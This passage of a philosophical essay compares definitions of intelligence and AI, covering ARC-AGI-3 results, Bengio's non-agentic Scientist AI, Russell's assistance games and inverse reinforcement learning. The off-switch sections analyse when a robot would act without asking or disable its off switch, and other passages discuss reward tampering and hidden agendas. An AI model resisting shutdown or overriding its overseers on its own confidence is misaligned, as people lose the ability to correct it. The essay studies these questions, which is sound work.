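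Suppose two programs learn a new board game and both reach a skill of 0.8. The difficulty is 0.5 and both have priors of 1. The first program used 1 unit of experience, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (1 + 1) = 0.2. The second used 9 units, so it scores 0.8 × 0.5 / (1 + 9) = 0.04. By this measure, the first is five times as intelligent, although both play equally well. A program that had practised every possible position would score 0 however well it played, because its difficulty would be 0.

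On this definition, the chess program's strength counts for little because its programmers built it in. The thermostat learns nothing. Linear regression is surprisingly efficient, since twenty flats may be enough for it to predict the price of the next one, but it can learn only one kind of relationship and would fail most of the other tasks that the definition averages over. The recommender has the same limitation and needs far more data. The next-word predictor is highly skilled, but its efficiency is lower because it needed an enormous amount of experience to gain that skill. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the newest language models, when they can't reason at length before answering, still do poorly on Chollet's first set of puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other.

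Chen objects that children often learn faster than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. The objection isn't decisive, because ordinary usage also supports Chollet. As Chen acknowledges, people are more likely to call a fast learner gifted than a child who knows a great many facts.

Another of Chen's objections is more serious. One student may learn quickly until she knows 90% of a subject and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her. Suppose the first student reaches 90% after 10 hours and 95% after 40, and the second reaches the same levels after 20 and 30. The first is more intelligent if the target is 90%, and the second is if it is 95%. No fact about the students settles which target is right, so an evaluator has to decide how much skill is enough, and that decision effectively sets a goal.

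### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has built a series of tests based on the idea. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or how to win. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that a million random moves would not beat any level after the introductory one. A player's efficiency depends on how many moves it needs the first time it sees a game.

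*ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the four abilities it tests, alongside exploring, modelling and planning. It describes an agent that must decide for itself what to aim at, partly from its "own intrinsic drive", but the games test whether a player can guess the evaluator's goal without instructions. The designers wrote a win condition for every level, and a player who set itself some other aim, such as making a pretty pattern, would score nothing. The definition therefore does not centre on the machine's own goals.

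When the foundation published the test in early 2026, people could solve every game and leading AI systems scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In one of its runs, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people even when they could win.

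The results depend on the evaluator's choices. Only moves count as experience, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without penalty. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. The foundation paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts. People might still score higher on a measure that divided skill by cost.

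Test scores also depend on what counts as part of the system. At its highest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had written for itself, and 98.6% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The model was the same in both cases, so whoever runs the test has to decide whether that memory is part of the system being measured.

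The foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not think that GPT-6 Astra has reached this, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings and the real world often has neither. It had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Even so, the series illustrates the moving standard. *ARC-AGI-3* describes its purpose as measuring the remaining gap between AI and human-level ability, which is "definitionally a moving target" and requires new tests as machines improve. This is sensible for a benchmark, but if a definition of intelligence moved in the same way, a machine would stop counting as intelligent whenever somebody designed a harder game.

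### Prediction

Others define intelligence as accurate prediction. Chen traces this definition's recent popularity to a theory that the brain's main function is to predict what will happen and correct itself when it is wrong. For example, a student who expects a 30-minute walk to school but is only halfway after 20 minutes revises her prediction and starts to run. Many intelligence tests also ask for predictions, such as the next shape in a sequence.

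The AI researcher David Gamez has proposed measuring machine intelligence by prediction. As Chen presents it, Gamez's argument treats every output of an AI system as a prediction. If engineers built the system for one goal, the accuracy of its predictions is the same as its success in reaching that goal. A measure of prediction would then give the same results as a goal-based one, without anyone having to identify the machine's goal.

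Chen replies that this holds at best for systems with a single goal. If a machine has several goals or creates new ones, it isn't clear that accuracy and success still coincide.

Even with a single goal, the better predictor can be worse at achieving it. Suppose one recommender offers dull videos and correctly predicts that users will click on 1% of them. Another predicts 20% for its videos and gets 10%. The first predicts better, but the second has ten times the click rate. Gamez's equation can be saved by treating each recommendation as a prediction of what the user will click, but then "accurate" just means "clicked", so the equation still depends on the goal of getting clicks.

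Chen also describes two people who both foresee rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is prediction, they are equally intelligent. Chen finds this unacceptable and proposes that intelligence combines the ability to predict with the ability to benefit from predictions. "Benefit" reintroduces goals, since what benefits people depends on what they want or need. It is easier than Chen allows to accept that the two people are equally intelligent. The one without an umbrella may like getting wet or may be careless, and carelessness isn't obviously a lack of intelligence.

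Defining intelligence as prediction is too broad. It excludes a thermostat, which only reacts to the present temperature, but it includes regression and the weather and earthquake forecasts that Chen offers as counterexamples. Meteorologists use forecasting programs that learned from past weather, which are usually called AI, alongside older programs that solve the equations of physics, which rarely are. Both predict the same temperatures, so a definition based only on prediction can't distinguish them, though it may correctly reflect how well each predicts. The next-word predictor does extremely well by this definition. The classical chess program is an awkward case because it predicts the opponent's best reply only to choose a move.

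Ma and Narayanan agree that machines can predict well without goals, but they argue that intelligence also requires motivation, an understanding of causes and the ability to learn from experience. They say that a purely predictive model does not rank its symbols from good to bad, so it has no reason to prefer one state of the world to another.

That is true, but it shows that prediction isn't intelligence only if intelligence requires preferring one state to another, and Ma and Narayanan include that requirement in their definition. Their argument about causes is better. A program that only watches can learn that umbrellas and rain go together without learning that opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain. To find out, it has to act and see what changes. A language model can read about other people's experiments, which weakens the objection, but reading helps less with questions nobody has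 investigated.

Someone evaluating predictions must still make choices, such as which questions to ask and how heavily to penalize confident mistakes. Once those are fixed, events determine which predictions were right. A forecast of rain is correct if it rains, whether or not anyone wanted rain. Accuracy is therefore the standard that depends least on anyone's wishes, which explains why the most developed proposal for intelligence without goals is a machine that predicts.

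### How Scientist AI would answer

Bengio and colleagues designed their Scientist AI by asking what makes something an agent, and they identify three "pillars" of agency. *Affordances* are the range of actions open to a system. *Goal-directedness* is its tendency to prefer one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. *Intelligence* consists of knowledge and the ability to learn, remember and reason. A system can have one without the others. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but can't move, may be highly intelligent but has no affordances.

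These categories sort the test machines fairly well. The thermostat favours 20 degrees over other temperatures and has almost no intelligence. The recommender favours clicks, and the chess program favours winning. The next-word predictor has a good deal of intelligence in this sense, and Bengio and colleagues say that a language model trained only to match human text isn't goal-directed, though they limit this claim to pretrained models. Developers usually then train a model to follow instructions and earn people's approval, which gives it goals. The models that companies deploy in 2026 have had this training and often work as agents.

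One objection is that a predictor prefers being right to being wrong. Bengio and colleagues' answer depends on how engineers score the predictor. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it rains on 30% of days that look like today, a forecast of 30% gets the best average score, and the scoring favours neither rain nor sunshine. If engineers count every rainy day twice, the best forecast becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. Bengio and colleagues would say that only the second forecaster has a preference. The two forecasters do differ, although the preference is about errors more than weather and presumably belongs to the engineers.

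Scientist AI would answer a question in three steps, giving the probability of a proposed answer. For example, someone might ask whether a patient will recover after taking a certain drug.

1. One part of the system proposes theories that might explain the medical data. Suppose there are two, which take 10 bits and 12 bits to write down.
2. It weights each theory by its simplicity and by how well it fits the data. Each extra bit halves the weight, so the first theory starts with four times the weight of the second. If the data are twice as probable under the second theory, the first ends up with twice the weight, which makes the final weights 2/3 and 1/3.
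3. Another part averages the theories' predictions. If the first gives the patient a 90% chance of recovery and the second gives 30%, the answer is 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 30% = 70%.

In practice there would be far too many theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average. The system would also distinguish between whether someone wrote a sentence and whether the sentence is true. A next-word predictor learns to repeat a common mistake because people often write it. Scientist AI is supposed to treat the author's error or wish to persuade as one possible cause of the sentence.

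Scientist AI would answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, so that it couldn't carry out a plan over time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in narrow fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models. A detailed design for intelligence without goals therefore exists, but no one has yet shown that it works.

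Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, would go further and stop describing AI in terms of agents. They regard words such as "goals" and "beliefs" as interpretations that people lay over operations on large arrays of numbers. But "prediction" is also an interpretation of those operations, so any reason this gives for dropping goals from a definition of intelligence applies equally to prediction.

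### Whether the goals stay out

Training could reintroduce goals. If engineers rewarded a system for accuracy over many years, it might do best by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose to train Scientist AI on a fixed dataset that its actions cannot alter. *AI Safety* (2026) calls this "consequence-invariant training". The system can forecast how installing a software patch would change the world, but causing that change would not improve its training score.

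Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to deal with. If a trusted system announces that a bank has a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and raise the risk to 90%. If it announces 5%, they may stay calm and the risk may really be 5%. Both answers would be accurate, so a hidden preference could determine which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. The question then has a single correct answer again, but that answer may be wrong for a customer who is about to read it.

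They also consider whether the system might adopt a theory with a hidden agenda. Ten extra bits of instructions would cut such a theory's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and an elaborate plan would need many more. This reasoning applies to the ideal calculation, which a real network only approximates. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a paper from Bengio's group, gives a more formal argument. To be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, provided that these patterns are rare at the start and that training behaves as assumed. Experiments are needed to test whether these conditions for keeping goals out hold in a large network.

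Even if training introduces no goals, using the system might. Suppose Ines's kitchen robot runs on such a predictor. A ten-line program uses it to estimate how likely she is to get her tea if the robot turns left or right, then picks the direction with the higher probability. After each move, the program gives the predictor the result and repeats the process. The robot now pursues a goal, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent in this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* likewise says its guarantees don't rule out using the predictor inside an agent.

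This is a serious problem for safety, but it supports separating intelligence from goals. The predictor did not change when it was connected to the robot. The goal is in the ten lines, and replacing "tea" with "juice" there would not make the robot any more or less clever. If intelligence required a goal, those ten lines would have created it, although nearly everything that makes the robot competent was already in the predictor.

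A critic could answer that a predictor with no goals can't do science, because scientists choose what to investigate. Bengio and colleagues want their system to help design experiments by working out which would reduce uncertainty most. Reducing uncertainty is an objective, and they recognise that a system pursuing it might tamper with the source of its information, so they would exclude such tampering from the experiments it may consider. A system that does more of the research by itself has a greater need for something like a goal to direct it.

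To say that one predictor is more intelligent than another, an evaluator has to choose which questions to compare them on. A machine could predict the position of every pebble on a beach and still be of no use to a doctor. Evaluators will usually choose questions that somebody wants answered, so the comparison depends on people's goals.

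## Defining AI by the satisfaction of human preferences

Stuart Russell would put people's goals at the centre of a definition of AI. He thinks researchers were wrong to define a machine's intelligence by its success at its own objectives. "A more sensible definition of AI would have machines pursuing our objectives," he writes.

### The argument for a new definition

In Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, Russell traces the mistake to researchers adopting a reasonable account of human intelligence and applying it unchanged to machines. Machines had no objectives of their own, so people supplied them.

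1. People are intelligent to the extent that their actions are likely to achieve their objectives. This account suits people, who are entitled to pursue their own ends.
2. Machines have no such entitlement.
3. People can give a machine objectives, but outside games and laboratories they can rarely state what they want completely and correctly.
4. A machine that is very good at achieving its stated objectives may therefore be very bad for people.
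5. A more sensible definition would have machines pursue people's objectives, which the machines must find out.

The claim about entitlement is weak support for a conclusion about intelligence, since a burglar can be highly intelligent in how he steals silver he has no right to. But Russell's argument doesn't need that claim. He also says that it isn't rational for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives that may well differ from their own. This requires only that people find it hard to say what they want, and they often do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by endlessly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

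How hard it is to specify an objective depends on the task. Winning at chess is easy to define, but no one can write down in advance everything that a patient, her family, her doctors and her insurer want from a medical treatment.

Russell proposes three principles for people who design AI:

- The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
- The machine is uncertain at first about what those preferences are.
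- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

"Preferences" covers everything a person cares about, including the distant future. "Behaviour" is just as broad and includes requests, commands, permissions and doing nothing. Russell's earlier version, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the machine has "no purpose of its own" and no innate desire to protect itself.

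### Success, design and quality

"Machines pursuing our objectives" could mean at least three things as a definition.

- *Success.* A machine is AI if it does satisfy people's preferences.
- *Design.* A machine is AI if its makers built it to satisfy people's preferences, whether or not it manages to.
- *Quality.* A machine is good AI to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences, and something else decides whether it is AI at all.

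Satisfying a person's preferences is different from being designed to satisfy them. Suppose one kitchen robot always fetches whatever is nearest the door. Ines happens to keep her tea there, so the robot satisfies her by luck. Another robot is built to satisfy her by watching her to learn what she likes. It fails because it sees her drinking juice on a day when she has run out of tea, and brings her juice from then on.

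If AI is defined as any machine that succeeds in satisfying its user's preferences, whether a machine is AI depends on who is using it and when. A chess program that always wins would be AI for a grandmaster who wants practice, but not for a child who wants to win sometimes. A recommender system that maximizes clicks might be AI early in the evening but not at midnight, when its user regrets staying up. An inspector couldn't classify a product until someone had used it. The definition would also include thermostats in most homes, because they keep the temperature where people want it.

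A machine's design is easier to check because its makers leave documents, but the result depends on how strictly one applies the design criterion. If the makers must have followed all three of Russell's principles, including the one about uncertainty, none of the five test machines is AI. Most of what the field has produced would not be AI either, since Russell wrote in 2022 that researchers had developed almost all AI systems of the time within the standard model.

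He treats a fixed objective as an extreme special case of his model, suitable where people can state the relevant objectives completely. This exception would readmit the chess program, and presumably also the thermostat and the regression, since their users know what they want from them. It would still exclude the recommender, which is much more plausibly AI than a thermostat is. It is unclear whether it would include the pretrained next-word predictor, because its makers trained it only to imitate text.

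If preferences determine only quality, all five machines can stay wherever ordinary usage puts them. The price is that preferences no longer define AI.

### How an assistance game works

Russell's principles have an exact mathematical form, the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a robot play the game in steps.

1. Chance fixes the starting situation and a number or set of numbers, θ, that determines the person's reward function. The person knows θ. The robot knows only how probable each value is.
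2. Both players observe the situation and act. In some versions, including the one in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees what the person does before it chooses.
3. Both get the same reward, which is whatever the result is worth to the person. The robot can't look this number up.
4. The robot revises its probabilities for θ in the light of what the person did, and play continues from the new situation.

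A solution to the game is the pair of policies, one for each player, that earns the most reward on average. The person "knows" θ only in the sense that she acts as if she did. Russell compares this to how people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the rule.

In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, and the robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

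Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples. A robot that expected this would infer that θ is below 0.5, take 0.25 as its best estimate, and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution to the game, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

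The person therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody gave either of them teaching or learning as an objective. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a reward function by watching someone's behaviour, leaves out these incentives because it assumes that the person acts as if the machine weren't there. It also doesn't specify what the machine should do with the reward function it infers. For example, a robot that watches its owner every morning can learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't try to get coffee for itself.

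Assistance games also treat rewards differently from ordinary reinforcement learning. A robot that maximises the rewards its owner gives it does best by taking control of them, for example by pressuring her to give the maximum every time. In an assistance game, her rewards are only evidence of what she wants. Russell points out that the robot would gain nothing by tampering with them and would be worse informed.

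Assistance games are hard to solve. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used about ten or fewer possible reward functions, in small grid worlds with goals such as collecting lemons. The paper's environment has about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward functions, far too many for a robot to consider one by one. It is still a simulation, and researchers fixed the list of possible goals beforehand.

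### When a robot lets people switch it off

The best-known result about assistance games comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has three options. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for a person to allow it or press the off switch.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 to Ines with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't.

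- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because Ines allows the plan only if it is good.

The robot therefore waits and leaves the switch alone. Waiting helps because Ines's answer depends on what the plan is worth to her. If a coin toss decided instead, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make the robot wait. If it couldn't learn more, only the average would matter, and it would behave exactly as if it were certain the plan was worth −2.

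Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person never makes a mistake, waiting is at least as good as either alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either well or badly. A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting.

But people make mistakes. Suppose the robot is more confident, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and Ines answers wrongly 20% of the time.

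- Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 7.2 − 0.4 = 6.8.

Now the robot does better for Ines by not asking her. At these odds, it stops deferring once she errs more than about 18% of the time, compared with about 43% at the earlier odds of 0.6 and 0.4. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives the general formula. It adds that the robot and the person can conflict even though the robot's only purpose is the person's good, because they may disagree about what that is.

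A robot can be right to refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot's confidence may be misplaced. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 but the robot believes 0.9 and 0.1, it acts at once and Ines loses 2 on average. Waiting for her answer would have gained her 3.2, even with her mistakes. Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

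Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, finds further gaps. A machine that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because new evidence is sometimes misleading. A machine may also mishear its owner's answer. In one of his examples, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to the assistant's owner is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistook a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, 2% of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7 and it would book without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes cases in which giving the person more information makes the machine defer less.

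The preference-based definition therefore does not require a machine to defer to people. A machine whose only objective is to satisfy Ines's preferences could still calculate that it has good reason to disable the switch.

### The goal that remains

The robot in an assistance game always has the objective of serving the person, but what that involves depends on who the person is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, begins by giving the robot "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human" and ends by recommending that designers "not put a specific purpose into the machine at all". These statements seem contradictory, but they are compatible if the second rules out only a specific purpose.

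Suppose Ines goes away and lends her kitchen to a guest who hates tea. A robot that assigns a fixed value to tea keeps making it, but the assistance robot soon stops. The goal "get this person what they want" is short, concerns an outcome, and predicts the assistance robot's behaviour with both Ines and the guest. Judged by whether a simple goal predicts its behaviour in new situations, the assistance robot has a goal at least as clearly as the other robot does.

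Russell's phrase "no purpose of its own" is about whom the purpose serves. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) likewise contrasts maximising people's preferences with robots that "pursue their own goals". A butler who cares only about his employer's wishes still has goals. Russell makes a similar point against letting an AI system choose its own objectives, saying that its criteria for choosing would be "meta-objectives". Finding out what Ines wants and then providing it is also a meta-objective.

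A definition that requires a machine to succeed in giving people what they want can leave out the machine's own goals, but one that requires the machine to be designed for that purpose involves its makers' goals as well as its users'. Under either definition, somebody has to identify what the users want. People can answer questions about their goals, which a thermostat can't, but their behaviour is an imperfect guide to their preferences.

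### Weapons and chairs

An autonomous weapon doesn't satisfy the preferences of the people it kills, and a recommender that maximises clicks may leave its users worse off by their own standards. If neither therefore counts as AI, the definition excludes the machines that many people most want AI laws to cover. A company could escape a law that used this definition by proving that its product had harmed its customers. Russell evidently doesn't accept this result, since he lists autonomous weapons among the concerns that AI raises, and in Science Focus he calls the programs that maximise clicks "AI algorithms".

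A defender could answer that the weapon satisfies an army's preferences and the recommender satisfies a company's. Both would then count as AI, but nearly everything people build satisfies somebody's preferences. The answer also gives up Russell's complaint that the recommender works against the people who use it. To keep that complaint, the definition needs a rule about whose preferences count.

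A graded version of the definition does better because it gives a harmful machine a low score instead of excluding it. In Science Focus, Russell calls a machine more "beneficial" the more likely it is to achieve people's objectives. Suppose a recommender scores −5, a thermostat 2 and an unplugged toaster 0. This is a sensible ranking by benefit but an absurd one by intelligence, since the toaster ranks above the recommender. Benefit and competence therefore need separate scales. Competence is also needed to explain why the recommender does so much harm, since one that was worse at getting clicks would do less damage.

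The definition also seems too broad. A good chair satisfies the preference for sitting comfortably, and its maker built it to do so. If Russell's definition covers only agents, which perceive and act, it excludes chairs but still includes thermostats, which sense the temperature and turn the heating on or off.

A definition could require the machine to learn what its user wants. Taken loosely, this doesn't help much, because even a leather shoe gradually moulds to its owner's foot, and a thermostat receives information about what the resident wants through its dial. Neither infers what a person wants from their behaviour. If a toddler playing with the dial turns it to 30 degrees, the thermostat heats the room to 30 degrees, whereas the robot in an assistance game would estimate how likely it is that anybody wants that temperature.

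Requiring inference about preferences gives a reasonable boundary, which excludes the chair, the shoe and the thermostat and includes the assistance robot. But inference is the main criterion separating AI from other things here, as it is in the EU's AI Act. The mention of preferences mainly excludes machines that draw inferences for some other purpose, such as the recommender, and most people think those machines are AI.

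A graded score helps here too. A chair satisfies one want of one person at a time, so a score averaged over many people with different wants would put it near zero, just as Legg and Hutter's formula does with the thermostat. Such a score would be much like their formula, with people in the environments and the users' preferences supplying the rewards. The main difference is that their agent receives its reward as it acts, while an assistant has to work out what the reward is. The score would be a good measure of the ability to help, but it would still be based on goals.

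### Whether the definition is only persuasion

"Intelligent" is a word of praise, so redefining it changes which machines get the praise. The philosopher Charles Stevenson described this kind of redefinition in "Persuasive Definitions", published in *Mind* in 1938 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Charles Leslie Stevenson*). A persuasive definition gives a familiar word a new meaning "without substantially changing its emotive meaning" (Stevenson, quoted in Aberdein 1998, *Persuasive Definition*). People use such definitions, consciously or not, to redirect attitudes.

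ICAR's *Definition (4)* recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a friend. One points out the friend's poor education, unsubtle mind, and weak conversation and literary references, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other replies that true culture is originality, which their friend has in abundance. The second speaker has transferred people's admiration for culture to originality without arguing that originality deserves it.

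Russell's proposal would be persuasive in this sense if all he did was tell the makers of a successful click-maximiser that true intelligence serves people. The charge applies more clearly to two of his critics. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, welcome his move away from fixed objectives but think he should go further, because people sometimes want pointless things. In their view, a machine that doesn't do what there is good reason to do "isn't really an intelligent machine", however well it satisfies human preferences. They want machines to reason about which ends are worth pursuing.

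It may well be desirable for machines to choose good goals, but this is hard to accept as a requirement for intelligence. If a collector wants ten thousand matchboxes sorted by weight and a robot designs an ingenious way to do it, the foolishness of the task reflects on the collector, not the robot. The definition would also be hard to apply, because people would first have to agree on which goals are good. And it still refers to goals, since it requires the machine to choose them well.

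Russell can defend his definition fairly well. Stevenson accepted that a persuasive definition can be legitimate, and Carnap's explications also change what words mean. The deciding question is whether Russell's reasons depend on redefining the word. They don't, since anyone can accept that fixed objectives are dangerous and still use "intelligent" in the old way. He does this himself when he uses "beneficial" as a separate word. He could add that the old definition was already somewhat flattering, because it applied a word people use to admire one another to machines that optimise whatever they are given.

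This defence doesn't resolve a practical worry. If harmful products didn't count as AI, the term "AI" would keep its good reputation no matter how much damage they did.

### An aim for the field

When Russell calls for a change in "the definition of AI itself", he may be redefining the field rather than offering a test of whether a machine is AI. He wants AI to stop being a field "concerned with pure intelligence, independent of the objective" and become one concerned with systems that are provably beneficial for humans. His principles are likewise instructions to designers. Wright and Sparks report that he and Norvig revised the fourth edition of their textbook to reflect these views, and a textbook is a natural place to tell students what to aim at.

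Most of the objections no longer apply under this interpretation. The aim of medicine is health, and a drug that makes people ill is still a medical product, though a bad one. Similarly, a harmful recommender is still AI, but it fails by the field's own standard. The chair is not a counterexample either, because carpenters can share an aim with AI researchers without doing AI research.

"Provably beneficial" means, in the simplest cases, that a person can expect more reward with the robot than without it, whatever her reward function is. The existing proofs cover simplified games and depend on assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs. Russell wants researchers to rebuild search, planning, reinforcement learning and every other area of the field without the assumption that the machine knows its objective. One can judge this research programme by its results without settling what "AI"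 means, but a funding body that adopted it would still need a separate definition to decide which applicants work on AI.

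## Inferring what people want from what they do

Applying a preference-based definition of AI requires knowing what people want. An inspector judging Ines's kitchen robot has to know whether she wanted the tea, and the robot has to work this out before it fetches anything. Under Russell's principles, both should look to her behaviour for evidence. Economists and engineers have methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, but each method depends on an assumption about how well people choose, and behaviour alone can't show whether that assumption is true.

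### Choices as evidence

The economist Paul Samuelson treated choices as *revealed preferences* in a 1948 paper. If Ines takes tea when she could have had juice at the same price, she prefers tea. An economist needs only a record of her choices, and can check it for consistency. If she also takes juice over water, and water over tea, no single ranking fits all three choices.

*Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) explains that, on this approach, advice improves someone's welfare only if it fits the preferences her choices reveal. The paper tests whether a language model can learn such preferences from past choices and give suitable advice on new ones. The model did so reliably for some kinds of decision maker or problem but persistently failed for others.

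Revealed preference assumes that people's choices always achieve what they want. Taken literally, it implies that someone who misses her train wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, say the method is often an acceptable approximation, but they point out that people who fail to reach an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

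Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to whole sequences of actions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal control system could work out the cost function it was minimising. Russell took it up in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000.

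A machine could copy what people do, but a copy of Ines's habits is useful only in her current kitchen. Her reward function would also predict what she would do in a new kitchen. But too many reward functions fit any record of behaviour. For example, a function that gives everything the same reward makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever she does.

### What noise hides and what it shows

People don't choose the same thing every time, even when nothing has changed. Researchers usually allow for this with the Boltzmann rule, under which the probability of choosing an option *c* is

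P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c)).

U(c) is the utility of option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, the probability of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where gap is the difference between their utilities.

Suppose Ines chooses tea over juice 88% of the time. The formula gives this rate if she values tea 2 units more than juice and β = 1, since 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.88. It gives the same rate if the gap is 1 and β = 2, because it depends only on the product of the gap and β. Her choices alone therefore can't distinguish a strong preference from one half as strong that she acts on twice as carefully.

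This is harmless if β never changes, because doubling all her utilities leaves her ranking unchanged. But people are more careful about some decisions than others. Suppose Ines also picks one sofa over another 88% of the time. If she is equally careful about sofas and drinks, the difference between the sofas matters as much to her as the difference between the drinks. If her β is twice as high for sofas, it matters half as much. A robot with time to correct only one wrong delivery would need to know which is true.

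Noise in someone's choices also helps show how much better one option is than another. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that someone who always takes the best option shows only which one it is. With β fixed at 1, choosing tea 88% of the time implies a gap of 2, and choosing it 60% of the time implies a gap of about 0.4.

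Some biases also help an observer infer what a person wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person can walk towards either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her path doesn't show which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows she is an optimist can infer her preference from her path.

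Cao and colleagues worked out how much of a person's reward function remains unknown even when an observer has her complete policy and knows exactly how noisy her choices are. Suppose she can be in 10 situations and has 4 possible actions in each, so her reward function consists of 40 numbers. Her policy gives four probabilities in each situation, but they must add up to 1, so only three are independent. That makes 30 independent numbers in all, 10 too few to determine the reward function.

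The missing information is how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from what it leads to. A woman who climbs a hill to a café every morning may like the climb or the coffee. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover her reward function, up to a constant, by seeing her act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. If the café closes and she still climbs the hill, she probably likes the climb. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds guarantees about how accurately one method can estimate rewards from limited data on behaviour.

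More observation therefore solves the problem when the observer already knows how a person turns her wants into actions. In real life, the observer doesn't start with this knowledge.

### One person and a cake

Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer without knowing the rule. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all her skill, biases and bad habits. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by supposing it already knows what she would do in every situation. It then has to split her behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

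Suppose Ines eats a slice of cake whenever there is one in the kitchen. At least three pairs fit.

| Her planner | Her reward for eating cake | What she does | What a helpful robot would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | +1 | Eats it | Buy more cake |
| Chooses the worst option | −1 | Eats it | Stop buying cake |
| Follows habit, whatever the reward | 0 | Eats it | Nothing in particular |

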